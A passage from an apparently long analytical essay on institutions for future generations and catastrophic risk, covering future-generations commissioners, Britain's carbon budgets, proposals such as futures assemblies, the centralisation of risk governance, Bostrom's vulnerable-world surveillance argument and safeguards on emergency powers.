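Hauser and colleagues call the game a great simplification. Its players knew the exact limit, whereas nobody knows where a climate tipping point lies. The game had no parties or lobbyists, and it did not model a world of separate states, where no global majority can bind a country that refuses. Most importantly for lasting institutions, each vote bound only the generation that cast it, and the next five players voted afresh. The experiment therefore shows how people can restrain their contemporaries, but it did not test how they could restrain their successors.

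Later experiments tried other remedies. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish members of their own generation, but this only partly sustained cooperation. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) found that players with a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves generally cooperated more, though not if they also heard recordings of people chatting. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021) reports that groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member acted as a deputy for future people. Several governments have tried something similar.

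### Bodies that represent the future

| Body | Powers | Money and staff | Life | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to study them | A small office in parliament | 2001–2006 | Influenced some bills; parliament appointed no successor |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | Investigate complaints, go to court and oppose harmful projects; mainly advice since 2012 | About 35 staff at first, fewer since | 2008–2012 in its full form | Handled hundreds of complaints; now a deputy ombudsman |
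| Finland's Committee for the Future | Answer the government's report on the future once each parliamentary term | 17 members of parliament and a small secretariat | Since 1993 | Regular debate, but little that anyone can trace in laws |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Advise and review public bodies, which must answer its recommendations | About £1.6 million a year | Since 2016 | Opposed a motorway that ministers later cancelled |
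| Britain's Climate Change Committee | Recommend emission limits and report on progress | A few million pounds a year | Since 2008 | Governments have adopted limits close to its advice |

Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, had no formal veto, but he could stall a bill by requesting more time. Members of parliament complained about interference and cost. John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that bodies with decisive powers are still too partisan to outlast a change of government, so they recommend starting with advisory ones.

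Two cases are weak evidence for that conclusion. Hungary's new government merged several ombudsmen into one office while it was rewriting the constitution, so the commissioner's powers may not have been the main reason for the change. The institutions that survived may also have lasted because they rarely obstructed anything a majority badly wanted.

A 2015 Welsh law tells public bodies to consider the long term, and the Welsh commissioner used it to argue against a motorway around Newport. The First Minister rejected the road in 2019, but he also cited its cost, so it is unclear how much the commissioner's advice influenced the decision. In the same year, a judge refused to hear a challenge brought under the law against a school closure, finding the law's duties too general for individuals to enforce.

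### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 combines independent advice with limits that courts can enforce. These limits, called carbon budgets, each cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. The Climate Change Committee recommends a level, the government proposes one, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The government may propose a higher or lower level than the committee recommends, as ECIU's *Analysis* explains in its account of the latest vote.

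The government must set each budget 12 years ahead, so ministers usually set limits for their successors while working to meet their predecessors' limits. This gives businesses time to plan. It also makes ambitious promises easier, because the ministers who make them will probably have left office by the time the hardest cuts are due.

Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) notes that the Act requires a plan capable of meeting the targets but does not specify which policies it must contain. The High Court ruled the government's plan unlawful in 2022 for giving too little detail, and ruled against the revised plan in 2024. Courts can order ministers to write a better plan, but they can't bring about the changes needed to meet the targets, such as households installing heat pumps and buying electric cars.

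Parliament approved the seventh budget in June 2026 by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026). It allows 535 million tonnes of emissions from 2038 to 2042, or 107 million a year, which is 87% below the 1990 level. The country met its first three budgets, largely by cleaning up electricity generation, and its advisers expect it to meet the next two. They also told the government in June that it was moving too slowly, according to the notice for the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026).

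The Act deserves some credit for this record, but it is hard to say how much, because the 2008 financial crisis cut emissions just as the first budget began, and Britain also taxed coal power and subsidised wind farms. Other countries evidently found the model useful. The number with framework climate laws rose from four in 2008 to 69 by 2025.

Support at home has weakened. In 2008, 465 members of the House of Commons backed the law and five voted against it. In October 2025, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal it. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, also rejects the net-zero target and led the polls in June 2026, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *No Deviation on Net Zero*. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) says the consensus broke after a gas price shock and rising living costs led people to blame the move to clean energy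 rather than dependence on fossil fuels.

Opponents have not yet put repeal to a vote. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a proposal by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie for 2 September. The procedure gives a backbencher a short speech and rarely produces a law. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, the Liberal Democrat MP Heylings, who opposed the motion, writes that the Conservatives dropped the plan the night before. She says they may have done so for a procedural reason, since Bowie had just become his party's energy spokesman and was no longer a backbencher.

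The Act therefore remains in force in December 2026, but a government with a majority could repeal it by ordinary legislation after the next election, due by August 2029. The present government says in *Energy security jobs and investment boost through climate action* that a limit for 2038 to 2042 gives investors a clear signal. Like the heat pump company, investors will rely less on that signal the more likely they think repeal is. Existing contracts that guarantee wind farms a price for their electricity would be harder to undo, because the government could face compensation claims if it cancelled them.

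The Conservatives had wanted a stronger law. In 2006 their leader, David Cameron, called for an independent body that could adjust the targets itself, but the Labour government kept that decision for ministers. A committee with that power might have prevented some delays, but it would also have given today's critics a better argument that unelected experts were running the country.

### Proposals for stronger institutions

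John and MacAskill want new research bodies inside governments, with broad mandates and freedom to choose their subjects. Professional associations could select the researchers, and the law could oblige legislators to respond to their reports. An American example, the Office of Technology Assessment, produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In one survey, 91% of congressional staff found its reports at least useful. Congress closed it anyway, so even a body that only gives advice needs protection from budget cuts.

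They also propose posterity impact statements for bills with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. These would resemble the environmental assessments that many countries require for large building projects. Equally likely harms would count the same whenever they occurred. An assessor who instead valued harm 3% less for each year of delay would count 19 deaths a century from now as roughly one death today. A similar British bill would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead, but it didn't become law.

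Impact statements can expose harmful bills but also delay useful ones. Opponents of a wind farm, for example, might go to court because a statement left out effects in the year 2150. In the forum discussion *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, one commenter suggested that a single agency should enforce the rule instead of the courts, because a government can replace an agency head who makes unreasonable decisions. This would avoid inconsistent rulings but would also let ministers dismiss an agency head for being too strict.

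A "futures assembly" would consist of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise on long-term questions. They would serve for around two years and be paid about as much as legislators. No government has a permanent body with exactly this mandate. Ireland's temporary assembly of 2016 led to the referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and it influenced the country's climate plan. France's climate convention of 2019–2020 was less successful. Its 150 citizens made 149 proposals, but the government weakened or rejected many of them.

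The most ambitious proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Most members would be ordinary citizens chosen at random, with some experts, and every law would need the consent of both houses. Later members would judge how well their predecessors' decisions had turned out and set their pensions accordingly. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative. One weakness is that the upper house could block the repeal of a climate law but could not make the other house pass one. The pension scheme also depends on every later parliament honouring it, and governments find such commitments hard to keep.

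In 2014, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a global constitutional convention focused on future generations. In his view, each generation is tempted to take benefits for itself and leave the burdens to later generations, and no existing body has the job of preventing this. Delegates would design institutions to do that job and recommend them for adoption, much as delegates in Philadelphia drafted the American constitution in 1787 and sent it to the states for approval.

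Gardiner's proposal leaves the design to the people who would have to live with it, which makes it fairer but also hard to evaluate in advance. It would face strong resistance. The Philadelphia delegates of 1787 were instructed only to revise the Articles of Confederation but replaced them, and governments that refused the UN Secretary-General an emergency platform would fear that a new convention would also exceed its mandate. Even without official backing, a convention could work out detailed designs for governments to consider after a catastrophe or a near miss.

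### Who may speak for people not yet born

Any body with real power over the future invites the complaint that nobody elected it. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that "the earth belongs to the living" and calculated that every law should expire after 19 years. Democracies have never gone that far, and they place some rights beyond the reach of an ordinary majority and let independent judges protect them. People alive today also bind their successors without their consent, for instance by emitting carbon dioxide that will stay in the air for centuries. These precedents are a convincing defense of bodies that advise or delay, since elected politicians still decide, but a weaker defense of a chamber that could veto laws indefinitely.

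We can't know everything future people will want. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would exhaust its cheap coal, and a commissioner for posterity at the time might have saved coal for people today to burn. But whatever else people want in 2100, they will need food and protection from disease, and they can't correct our mistakes if a catastrophe has killed them. Our ignorance is therefore a good reason to keep a body that represents them out of detailed planning, but it doesn't justify neglecting global catastrophic risks.

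Interest groups may also try to capture an institution that claims to represent people who can never contradict it. An oil company could say that future people need economic growth, and an AI company could say that they need its next model as soon as possible. Ministers could appoint their friends. John and MacAskill would limit these dangers through random selection, high pay, fairly short terms and public deliberation. Random selection keeps out party donors and career politicians, but new members would still depend on the staff and experts who brief them. They would need the power to call experts of their own choice.

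### What the UN declaration has produced

In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the declaration, which isn't legally binding, they promised to take account of future people's interests, partly through better forecasting and closer attention to the long-term effects of policy. They also took note of a plan for a special envoy, who could advise and persuade governments but not compel them.

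More than two years later, the visible follow-up is mainly research and discussion. United Nations University's *Future generations* lists April 2026 reports on short-sighted government and on states' duties to later generations, and a December podcast about Wales. The university still describes practical ways to govern for the long term as underexplored. Such work may help a government that already wants to act, but it does not put pressure on reluctant governments.

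The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion has more legal weight than the declaration. The judges said that states should take due account of future generations when they make climate policy. The General Assembly requested the opinion in 2023, before states adopted the declaration, so the opinion can't count as a result of the declaration. States plan to review the declaration in 2028.

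### Rules that are hard to repeal and rules that are easy to revise

A law with a 20% chance of repeal at each of the next six elections has about a 26% chance of surviving them all. If constitutional protection lowered the chance of repeal to 5% each time, the chance of survival would rise to 74%. The same protection would make a mistaken law equally hard to repeal.

Germany's constitution has both strengthened and hindered climate policy. Since 1994, it has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. In 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the burden until after 2030, and parliament brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. But the constitution also limits government borrowing, under a rule politicians adopted in 2009 partly to spare future generations from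 debt. In 2023, the same court voided €60 billion of funding for climate and energy projects because it breached that limit. Parliament loosened the limit only in 2025, when the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens assembled the required two-thirds majority.

Other protections are less rigid than a constitutional clause. *Institutions for Future Generations*, a catalogue of possible designs, describes a voting rule that would let a set minority of legislators delay or veto a bill they judged harmful to future people, although courts could overturn their decision. This rule would help defend existing safeguards but would be less suitable for introducing new ones, because the minority could obstruct those too.

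| Risk | What should be hard to change | What officials should be able to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | The net-zero date and the duty to set limits years ahead | Subsidies and technical standards, with reviews every few years |
| AI | Duties to test models, report serious incidents and stop when safeguards fail | Computing thresholds, required tests and security standards, within months |
| Biology | The ban on biological weapons, and duties to contain organisms and screen DNA orders | Screening software, lists of dangerous sequences and laboratory procedures, within months |

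Climate policy needs a stable direction because power stations and buildings last for decades. A target that changed at every election would discourage the investments needed to meet it. Policies can still change as technology improves. Britain's Act allows ministers to alter an existing budget, but only if circumstances have changed significantly and they have taken the committee's advice. The Paris Agreement likewise combines a fixed goal with pledges that states revise every five years.

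In AI, a rule can become useless while parliament is still debating it. If costs keep falling at the rate mentioned earlier, a developer three years from now could match today's models for about a thirtieth of the cost, perhaps without crossing a computing threshold written into today's law. Legislators would do better to put the duty to control dangerous models in the law and let a regulator change the threshold. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission that power. Biology needs a similar division between lawmakers and regulators, because DNA screening software also becomes outdated.

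If officials can revise rules quickly, they can also weaken them quickly. A legislature could require the regulator to publish its evidence, seek independent advice and show that each change preserves the level of protection. The old rule should also stay in force until a new one is ready. The American government instead dropped its old DNA screening requirement more than two years before the replacement takes full effect. Expiry dates can also leave gaps. In September 2023, Congress let parts of the main American law on pandemic preparedness lapse because members couldn't agree on its renewal.

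Legal protection does little for a policy that nobody wants any more, so a commitment also needs people who benefit from it now. Wind farm workers and investors will defend a climate law, but people who don't know they were spared an epidemic cannot defend the preparations that protected them. Governments could give pandemic preparations some of the same support by making them useful every year. A laboratory that tests for ordinary flu keeps its staff trained and has patients who would notice if it closed. California's mobile hospitals sat in storage, so few people noticed their loss until 2020.

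## One institution for every catastrophic risk, or several

The mobile hospitals that California gave up would have been as useful after an earthquake as in an epidemic. Many other preparations, from grain stores to forecasting teams, help against several hazards, which is a reason to put one institution in charge of them. But few people can judge both a coal tax and a virus laboratory, and the two jobs need different legal powers.

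*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines this choice for AI. The paper defines centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised because most of its rules come under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental protection is much less centralised, with hundreds of treaties and no common authority. Most of the paper's evidence comes from fields other than AI, so it is easy to try its criteria on other hazards.

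### What a common body could do better

Separate treaties can work against each other. Members of the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to switch from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons, which for years added to the warming that the climate treaties were meant to limit. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show what happens when nobody has authority over overlapping treaties. A common body might have made members address the conflict sooner, though manufacturers would still have needed a substitute for CFCs.

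Unknown risks are another reason for a common body, since governments can't create a specialised agency for a danger that nobody has noticed. It took experts from several fields to recognise the danger of mirror bacteria. A common body could pay such experts to meet regularly, and Cihon and colleagues add that a powerful body could act on their forecasts.

A single institution would also be cheaper to take part in. Small states, charities and campaign groups struggle to send delegates to every negotiation. Each separate AI body also has to hire its own machine-learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

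A serious weakness of a shared forecasting office is that every ministry inherits its mistakes. Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because planners had concentrated on influenza. Suppose a single office notices 80% of new dangers, while three smaller offices each notice 60%. If the smaller offices err independently, all three would miss the same danger only 6.4% of the time, compared with 20% for the single office. They would also raise more false alarms. If each independently did so 10% of the time, at least one would raise a false alarm 27% of the time. Governments would probably do best to share the data and keep more than one team to interpret it.

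Finally, a single body would give parliaments and journalists someone to question when preparations lapse. But other ministries may treat catastrophic risk as that body's job alone.

### What a common body could do worse

Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later talks also covered services and patents, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do.

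A common body must also choose between many members and strict rules. Negotiators kept the Paris Agreement's legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States left anyway. Separate agreements let a reluctant power accept some duties and refuse others. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of accepting new climate rules, a 60% chance of accepting biological rules and a 50% chance of accepting AI rules. If these decisions are independent, the state has a 24% chance of accepting all three as a single package, and a 96% chance of accepting at least one if it can choose among them. But a package allows bargains that separate talks do not, such as a poor country accepting laboratory inspections in exchange for climate aid.

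Cihon and colleagues cite the WTO as evidence that a central body can be powerful. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. This power has a downside for the environment, because trade restrictions helped make the Montreal Protocol work. A common body for catastrophic risk might likewise neglect the hazards whose advocates had the least influence when states wrote its rules.

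Central bodies can also be brittle, failing suddenly instead of adapting. In December 2019, the WTO's appeal court stopped hearing new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. This meant a single member could leave trade disputes without a final ruling. If states had given the same court disputes over pathogens and AI, those would have stalled too. The public failure of a flagship institution can discredit later and better proposals, and an institution that survives but achieves little may block them.

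Lobbyists may find one institution easier to influence than several. Cihon and colleagues cite corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as an example, but an independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, though it criticised how the organisation handled conflicts of interest. Having several institutions does not guarantee protection, because rich states and companies can afford to send representatives to every meeting.

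The last criterion is forum shopping, in which a state takes its case to whichever body is most likely to agree. This can weaken strict rules but can also offer a way around a deadlock. The table applies the criteria to all three risks.

| Criterion | AI | Climate | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | Useful against a few rich developers | Useful where treaties conflict, as over hydrofluorocarbons | Useful for linking human health, animal health and laboratory safety |
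| Cost of taking part | High for small states as new forums multiply | High, with hundreds of environmental treaties | High for countries with few laboratories and officials |
| Slowness | A severe problem, since models change within months | Harmful, because each year of delay uses up carbon budget | A severe problem in an outbreak, less so for building standards |
| Members against strictness | A few states could begin with strict rules | Large emitters have to join | Nearly every state matters, because an outbreak can start anywhere |
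| Brittleness | An outdated rule may miss new systems | A deadlock delays every sector at once | A captured or distrusted body may not receive outbreak reports |
| Forum shopping | Developers may seek the loosest standard | Small groups can move ahead of a deadlocked summit | States may move disputes over vaccines to trade bodies |

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether existing institutions begin to organise themselves. Catastrophic risk as a whole covers a much less coherent set of issues than AI does. Emissions limits and laboratory inspections have almost no rules in common, so the case for a single regulator is weaker than the case for sharing particular services.

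### Hazards that escalate

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction spends most of its time on smaller disasters but has begun to consider larger ones. It had already compiled a catalogue of 302 hazards with the International Science Council, from floods and pesticides to meteorites. For *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, published by the office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of these hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses, a review of earlier research and two rounds of expert discussion.

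The ten hazards that ranked highest were volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure failure, attacks on internet-connected devices, war between states, and environmental damage from war. Respondents pointed out that the catalogue lacked climate change and AI. Stauffer and colleagues treat these two mainly as amplifiers, which make other hazards more likely or more harmful. For example, warming can spread disease and reduce harvests, and AI could help someone design a pathogen.

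The ranking measures how much respondents agreed, not how likely each catastrophe is. All 26 people who judged war between states thought it could escalate, whereas opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. The researchers dropped hazards with fewer than five answers, but a hazard with only five could still score 100%, the same as war, if all five people agreed. It would be unwise to divide a budget according to this list. It is mainly useful for showing that a catalogue of hundreds of hazards can omit two of the most important.

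Stauffer and colleagues then looked for traits that dangerous hazards share, hoping that institutions built around those traits could also cope with surprises. They paired each trait with a common weakness in government and a past disaster. The table lists five of their ten pairings, with a remedy that seems to follow from each.

| Trait | Weakness | Past case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | Governments react late | West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, with more than 11,000 deaths | Money and staff that officials can send before a disaster is obvious |
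| Effects that spread between sectors | Agencies don't coordinate | Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 | Joint exercises and agreed lines of communication |
| Damage beyond normal capacity | Emergency services run out of people and supplies | Hurricane Katrina in 2005 | Plans for losing the usual responders |
| Uncertainty | Officials rely on a poor first estimate | Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 | Several estimates, with regular revision |
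| Origin in new technology | Rules lag behind research | Bird flu experiments of 2011 | Reviewers who can change technical rules quickly |

Few hazards have all ten traits. A volcanic eruption doesn't reproduce as a virus does, and it doesn't come from technology. The list is therefore more useful for checking a plan than for sorting hazards. For instance, an official could ask whether any given plan would still work if the damage doubled every week or the telephone network failed.

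One recommendation is to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing. The agreements against grain export bans mentioned earlier would be one example. These measures can help even when nobody knows which hazard will strike first.

A system of separate agencies can miss risks such as volcanic eruptions. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century. Such an eruption is smaller than the super-eruptions discussed earlier, but it could cool the world for years and leave between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people short of food. The researchers found no global fund dedicated to preparing for one. Because no industry causes eruptions and no ministry regulates them, a common body might be the only one with a reason to seek that funding.

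They don't recommend a world authority, because no institution has the legitimacy to act alone on a global scale. Within each country, they would make the centre of government responsible for catastrophic risks instead of adding them to the duties of disaster agencies. That seems sensible, since a disaster agency rarely has the authority to overrule a finance or defence ministry.

### Dividing the work

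Governments can divide the work by function instead of choosing between one institution and many. They can share what is useful against several hazards and leave specialised rules to experts.

| Function | Who should run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and risk registers | A common office for the data, with several independent teams | Hazards interact, but one team can be wrong |
| Food, fuel, tents and generators | A common reserve | People need them in most disasters |
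| Exercises | A common office, with every agency taking part | They reveal plans that conflict |
| Emissions rules | Climate and energy bodies | The rules affect whole economies for decades |
| Laboratory and DNA controls | Biological safety bodies | Inspectors need to understand organisms and equipment |
| AI inspection | AI safety institutes | Inspectors need access to chips, models and company secrets |
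| Choice between conflicting emergency orders | The head of government, with a permanent staff | Specialists can't overrule one another |

Sharing a reserve saves money only when its users don't all need it at the same time. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of needing 1,000 generators in a given year. Separate reserves would require 10,000 generators. If the disasters are independent, a common reserve of 4,000 would be enough in 99.8% of years. But a catastrophe that struck all ten countries would leave the common reserve 6,000 short. A shared reserve sized for ordinary disasters is therefore too small for a global one.

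### A drought, an outbreak and a cyberattack

Suppose a country that imports much of its food has a severe drought. Farming families move to crowded camps near the capital, where a respiratory disease spreads. A criminal gang then locks the main port's computers and demands a ransom, expecting a government in trouble to pay quickly.

Three agencies that each studied one hazard could badly underestimate the chance of a drought, an outbreak and an attack in the same year. Say the yearly chances are normally 10% for the drought, 5% for the outbreak and 2% for the attack. If the events were unrelated, all three would occur in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But suppose the drought raises the chance of an outbreak to 15%, and the two together raise the chance of an attack to 10%. All three would then occur in the same year about once in 670 years. A shared risk register would make someone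 responsible for estimating those links.

The agencies' plans may also rely on the same equipment. If the health ministry expects to use 300 army lorries, the food ministry 400 and the energy ministry 200, a fleet of 500 is enough for any one plan, but all three together need 900. A joint exercise would quickly reveal the shortage.

During the crisis, most decisions still belong with specialists. Doctors should decide how to isolate patients, and network engineers which machines to disconnect, without waiting for a general emergency office to learn their fields. If an AI agent might have carried out the attack, AI inspectors should get the agent's records from its developer. Biologists would investigate whether the disease came from an animal or a laboratory.

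Some decisions involve more than one of these fields. Health officials want to close crowded food markets, while food officials want to keep them open. Engineers want to shut down the port's computers for a week, but ships full of grain are waiting outside. Somebody has to weigh infections against hunger, and in a national crisis that should be the head of government, who can answer to parliament for the choice.

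The common office would need the power to demand information and make ministries take part in exercises. Otherwise, the health ministry could skip an exercise and nobody would discover the missing lorries. The office would not need the power to write laboratory rules or set a carbon price.

This division works less well between countries. If the same drought hit several grain exporters, no global authority could order them to keep selling, and states have declined to create a standing UN emergency platform. Countries would have to rely on export agreements made beforehand and on separate organisations that are used to working together.

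### The case for much stronger powers

Bostrom argued in 2019 that some inventions would make modest institutions like these inadequate. If almost anyone could destroy a city, states would need extremely effective preventive policing to stop every attempt. If states had strong reasons to cause devastation, the world would need global governance able to restrain them.

He considered milder remedies and found each one incomplete. Governments may fail to keep a dangerous discovery secret, and someone else can make the same discovery. They can restrict rare materials but not glass or batteries. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to be caught.

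Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would also do little to lower the risk. Suppose 10,000 such people exist, and a catastrophe requires between one and 10,000 of them, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 100% to about 92%. Bostrom thought a reduction of 5% or 10% was plausible for a halving of this kind.

To show what sufficient policing might look like, he imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would search the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers could question the wearer or send police. He calculated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

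Accuracy would be a harder problem than cost. Bostrom suggested that after attackers had ruined a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the world has about 8,000 of them. To catch them all within that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000, which would still mean imprisoning about 800,000 innocent people.

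The argument applies very unevenly to the three risks. Even for his extreme version of global warming, Bostrom saw no need to stop individual emissions in advance. Emissions take time to build up, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and a few can go unpunished without causing disaster. Climate policy does lack a way to make states take part. A pathogen that one person could release is the strongest case for preventive policing, while a dangerous AI race between states would call mainly for global governance. An institution strong enough to handle the worst biological case would therefore have far more power over people than it would need to deal with climate change.

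Bostrom argued for acting early because surveillance systems and international agreements take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. A state could build the system and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledged that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He also suggested that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one in a crisis.

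### When the remedy is a danger

A world government could itself be a single point of failure. Bostrom noted that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, there might be no rival system to show that another way was possible. Surveillance could also protect dictators from rebellion and make ordinary people afraid to say anything unusual.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe surveillance as his "preferred solution". This overstates his position, because he explicitly declined to judge whether its benefits outweighed its dangers. Their better point is that a politician who wants more power can quote the remedy and leave out the conditions.

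The disagreement is partly about how likely Bostrom's hypothesis is to be true. Suppose universal surveillance would cut the chance of devastation by 50 percentage points if the hypothesis is true and by nothing if it is false, and would add five points to the chance of lasting tyranny in either case. If tyranny is as bad as devastation, surveillance is worthwhile only if the hypothesis has more than a 10% chance of being true. Nobody has a reliable figure for any of these quantities. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

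Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt whether open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever, but he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions. Like Bostrom, he supports differential technological development, which means speeding up protective inventions, such as better outbreak monitoring, relative to dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can reliably tell years ahead which inventions will prove dangerous, and that outright bans may be simpler. They cite the treaty against hostile weather modification as a case where states did hold back a technology. Military planners may have had little use for that technology anyway, so the treaty is weak evidence that states would hold back weapons that give an army a large advantage.

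### What governments have done with emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp call the habit of answering danger with more central authority the "Stomp Reflex". Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, giving American security agencies wider powers of surveillance and detention. Congress set expiry dates for 16 of the surveillance provisions but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

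In 2014, an official American privacy board found no case in which the bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, but it judged a more targeted programme for monitoring foreigners' communications to be valuable. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right to doubt mass surveillance, but these findings don't show that all surveillance is useless.

A study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers available, after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This suggests that the powers may contribute to deaths but doesn't prove it, because countries with many such powers may also have weaker public services.

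The nuclear example is more troubling because the president's power to order a launch alone has lasted so long. The United States granted that power out of fear of a sudden attack. The rule was meant to protect a democracy, but it put a decision that could kill millions of people outside the control of Congress, the courts and voters.

The pandemic produced mixed evidence. Governments used emergency measures more in 2020 than in any earlier year, according to Cremer and Kemp, but that is unsurprising, since the disease reached almost every country. Most democracies eventually lifted their lockdowns, but in March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed the government to rule by decree without an expiry date. Parliament ended that arrangement in June, but the government later declared new emergencies over Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.

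### Democratic control and other safeguards

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to help decide which catastrophic risks are worth taking and which remedies are acceptable. They argue that because everyone bears these risks, a small group of experts should not choose for them. They cite research suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a more skilled but uniform one. They also expect voters to reject extreme plans that would sacrifice many living people for a speculative benefit.

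Good evidence supports part of this case. Democracies have a strong record of preventing famine, and in the resource game described earlier, a vote stopped a selfish minority from ruining the pool. But elected politicians passed the Patriot Act, and American voters have rewarded disaster relief more than preparation. Cremer and Kemp would reply that a hurried vote after an attack is not the deliberation they have in mind. So their approach is most useful for setting limits in calm times, including in citizens' assemblies, which an official with two hours to contain a cyberattack can't consult.

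Democratic control is harder to arrange internationally than within a state, because an international body answers to governments, some of which aren't accountable to voters. This is a strong reason to give such a body powers over information and supplies before any power over individuals.

| Danger | Safeguard | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A body takes on new tasks | A short list of powers that only legislators can extend | Officials stretch the meaning of "emergency" |
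| Temporary powers become permanent | An expiry date, with a fresh vote for each renewal | Legislators renew by habit |
| Officials abuse powers in secret | Courts with access to the records, and published reports afterwards | Nobody knows there is anything to challenge |
| One faction captures the body | Several independent institutions must approve its strongest actions | The same party appoints them all |

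Courts can be effective but late. In 2015, an American appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records, and Congress ended the programme that year. The case was possible only because Edward Snowden had leaked evidence of the programme in 2013. Courts need a way to learn about secret measures without relying on leaks, such as an inspector who must report them to the judges.

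Bostrom proposed a technical version of shared control, called structured transparency. A surveillance system would work only with permission from several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for the task. Suppose there are three parties, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency. If all three must agree, there is a 0.1% chance that corrupt parties could control the system, but only a 73% chance that all three will be available. If any two are enough, those chances rise to 2.8% and 97%. How many parties should have to agree depends on whether delay or abuse would do more harm.

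Expiry dates suit powers better than preparations. A power to close roads should end unless legislators renew it, but a grain reserve will soon be empty if it loses its budget every two years. Cihon and colleagues recommend expiry dates and regular renegotiation for central institutions too, because these create a chance to fix a bad design.

South Africa's constitution has one of the better rules for emergencies. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless parliament extends it, and every extension after the first requires a 60% majority. During Covid-19, however, the government used a separate disaster law that let a minister extend its measures month by month, and they lasted just over two years without a parliamentary vote to renew them. Limits on emergency powers therefore have to cover every law that grants such powers.
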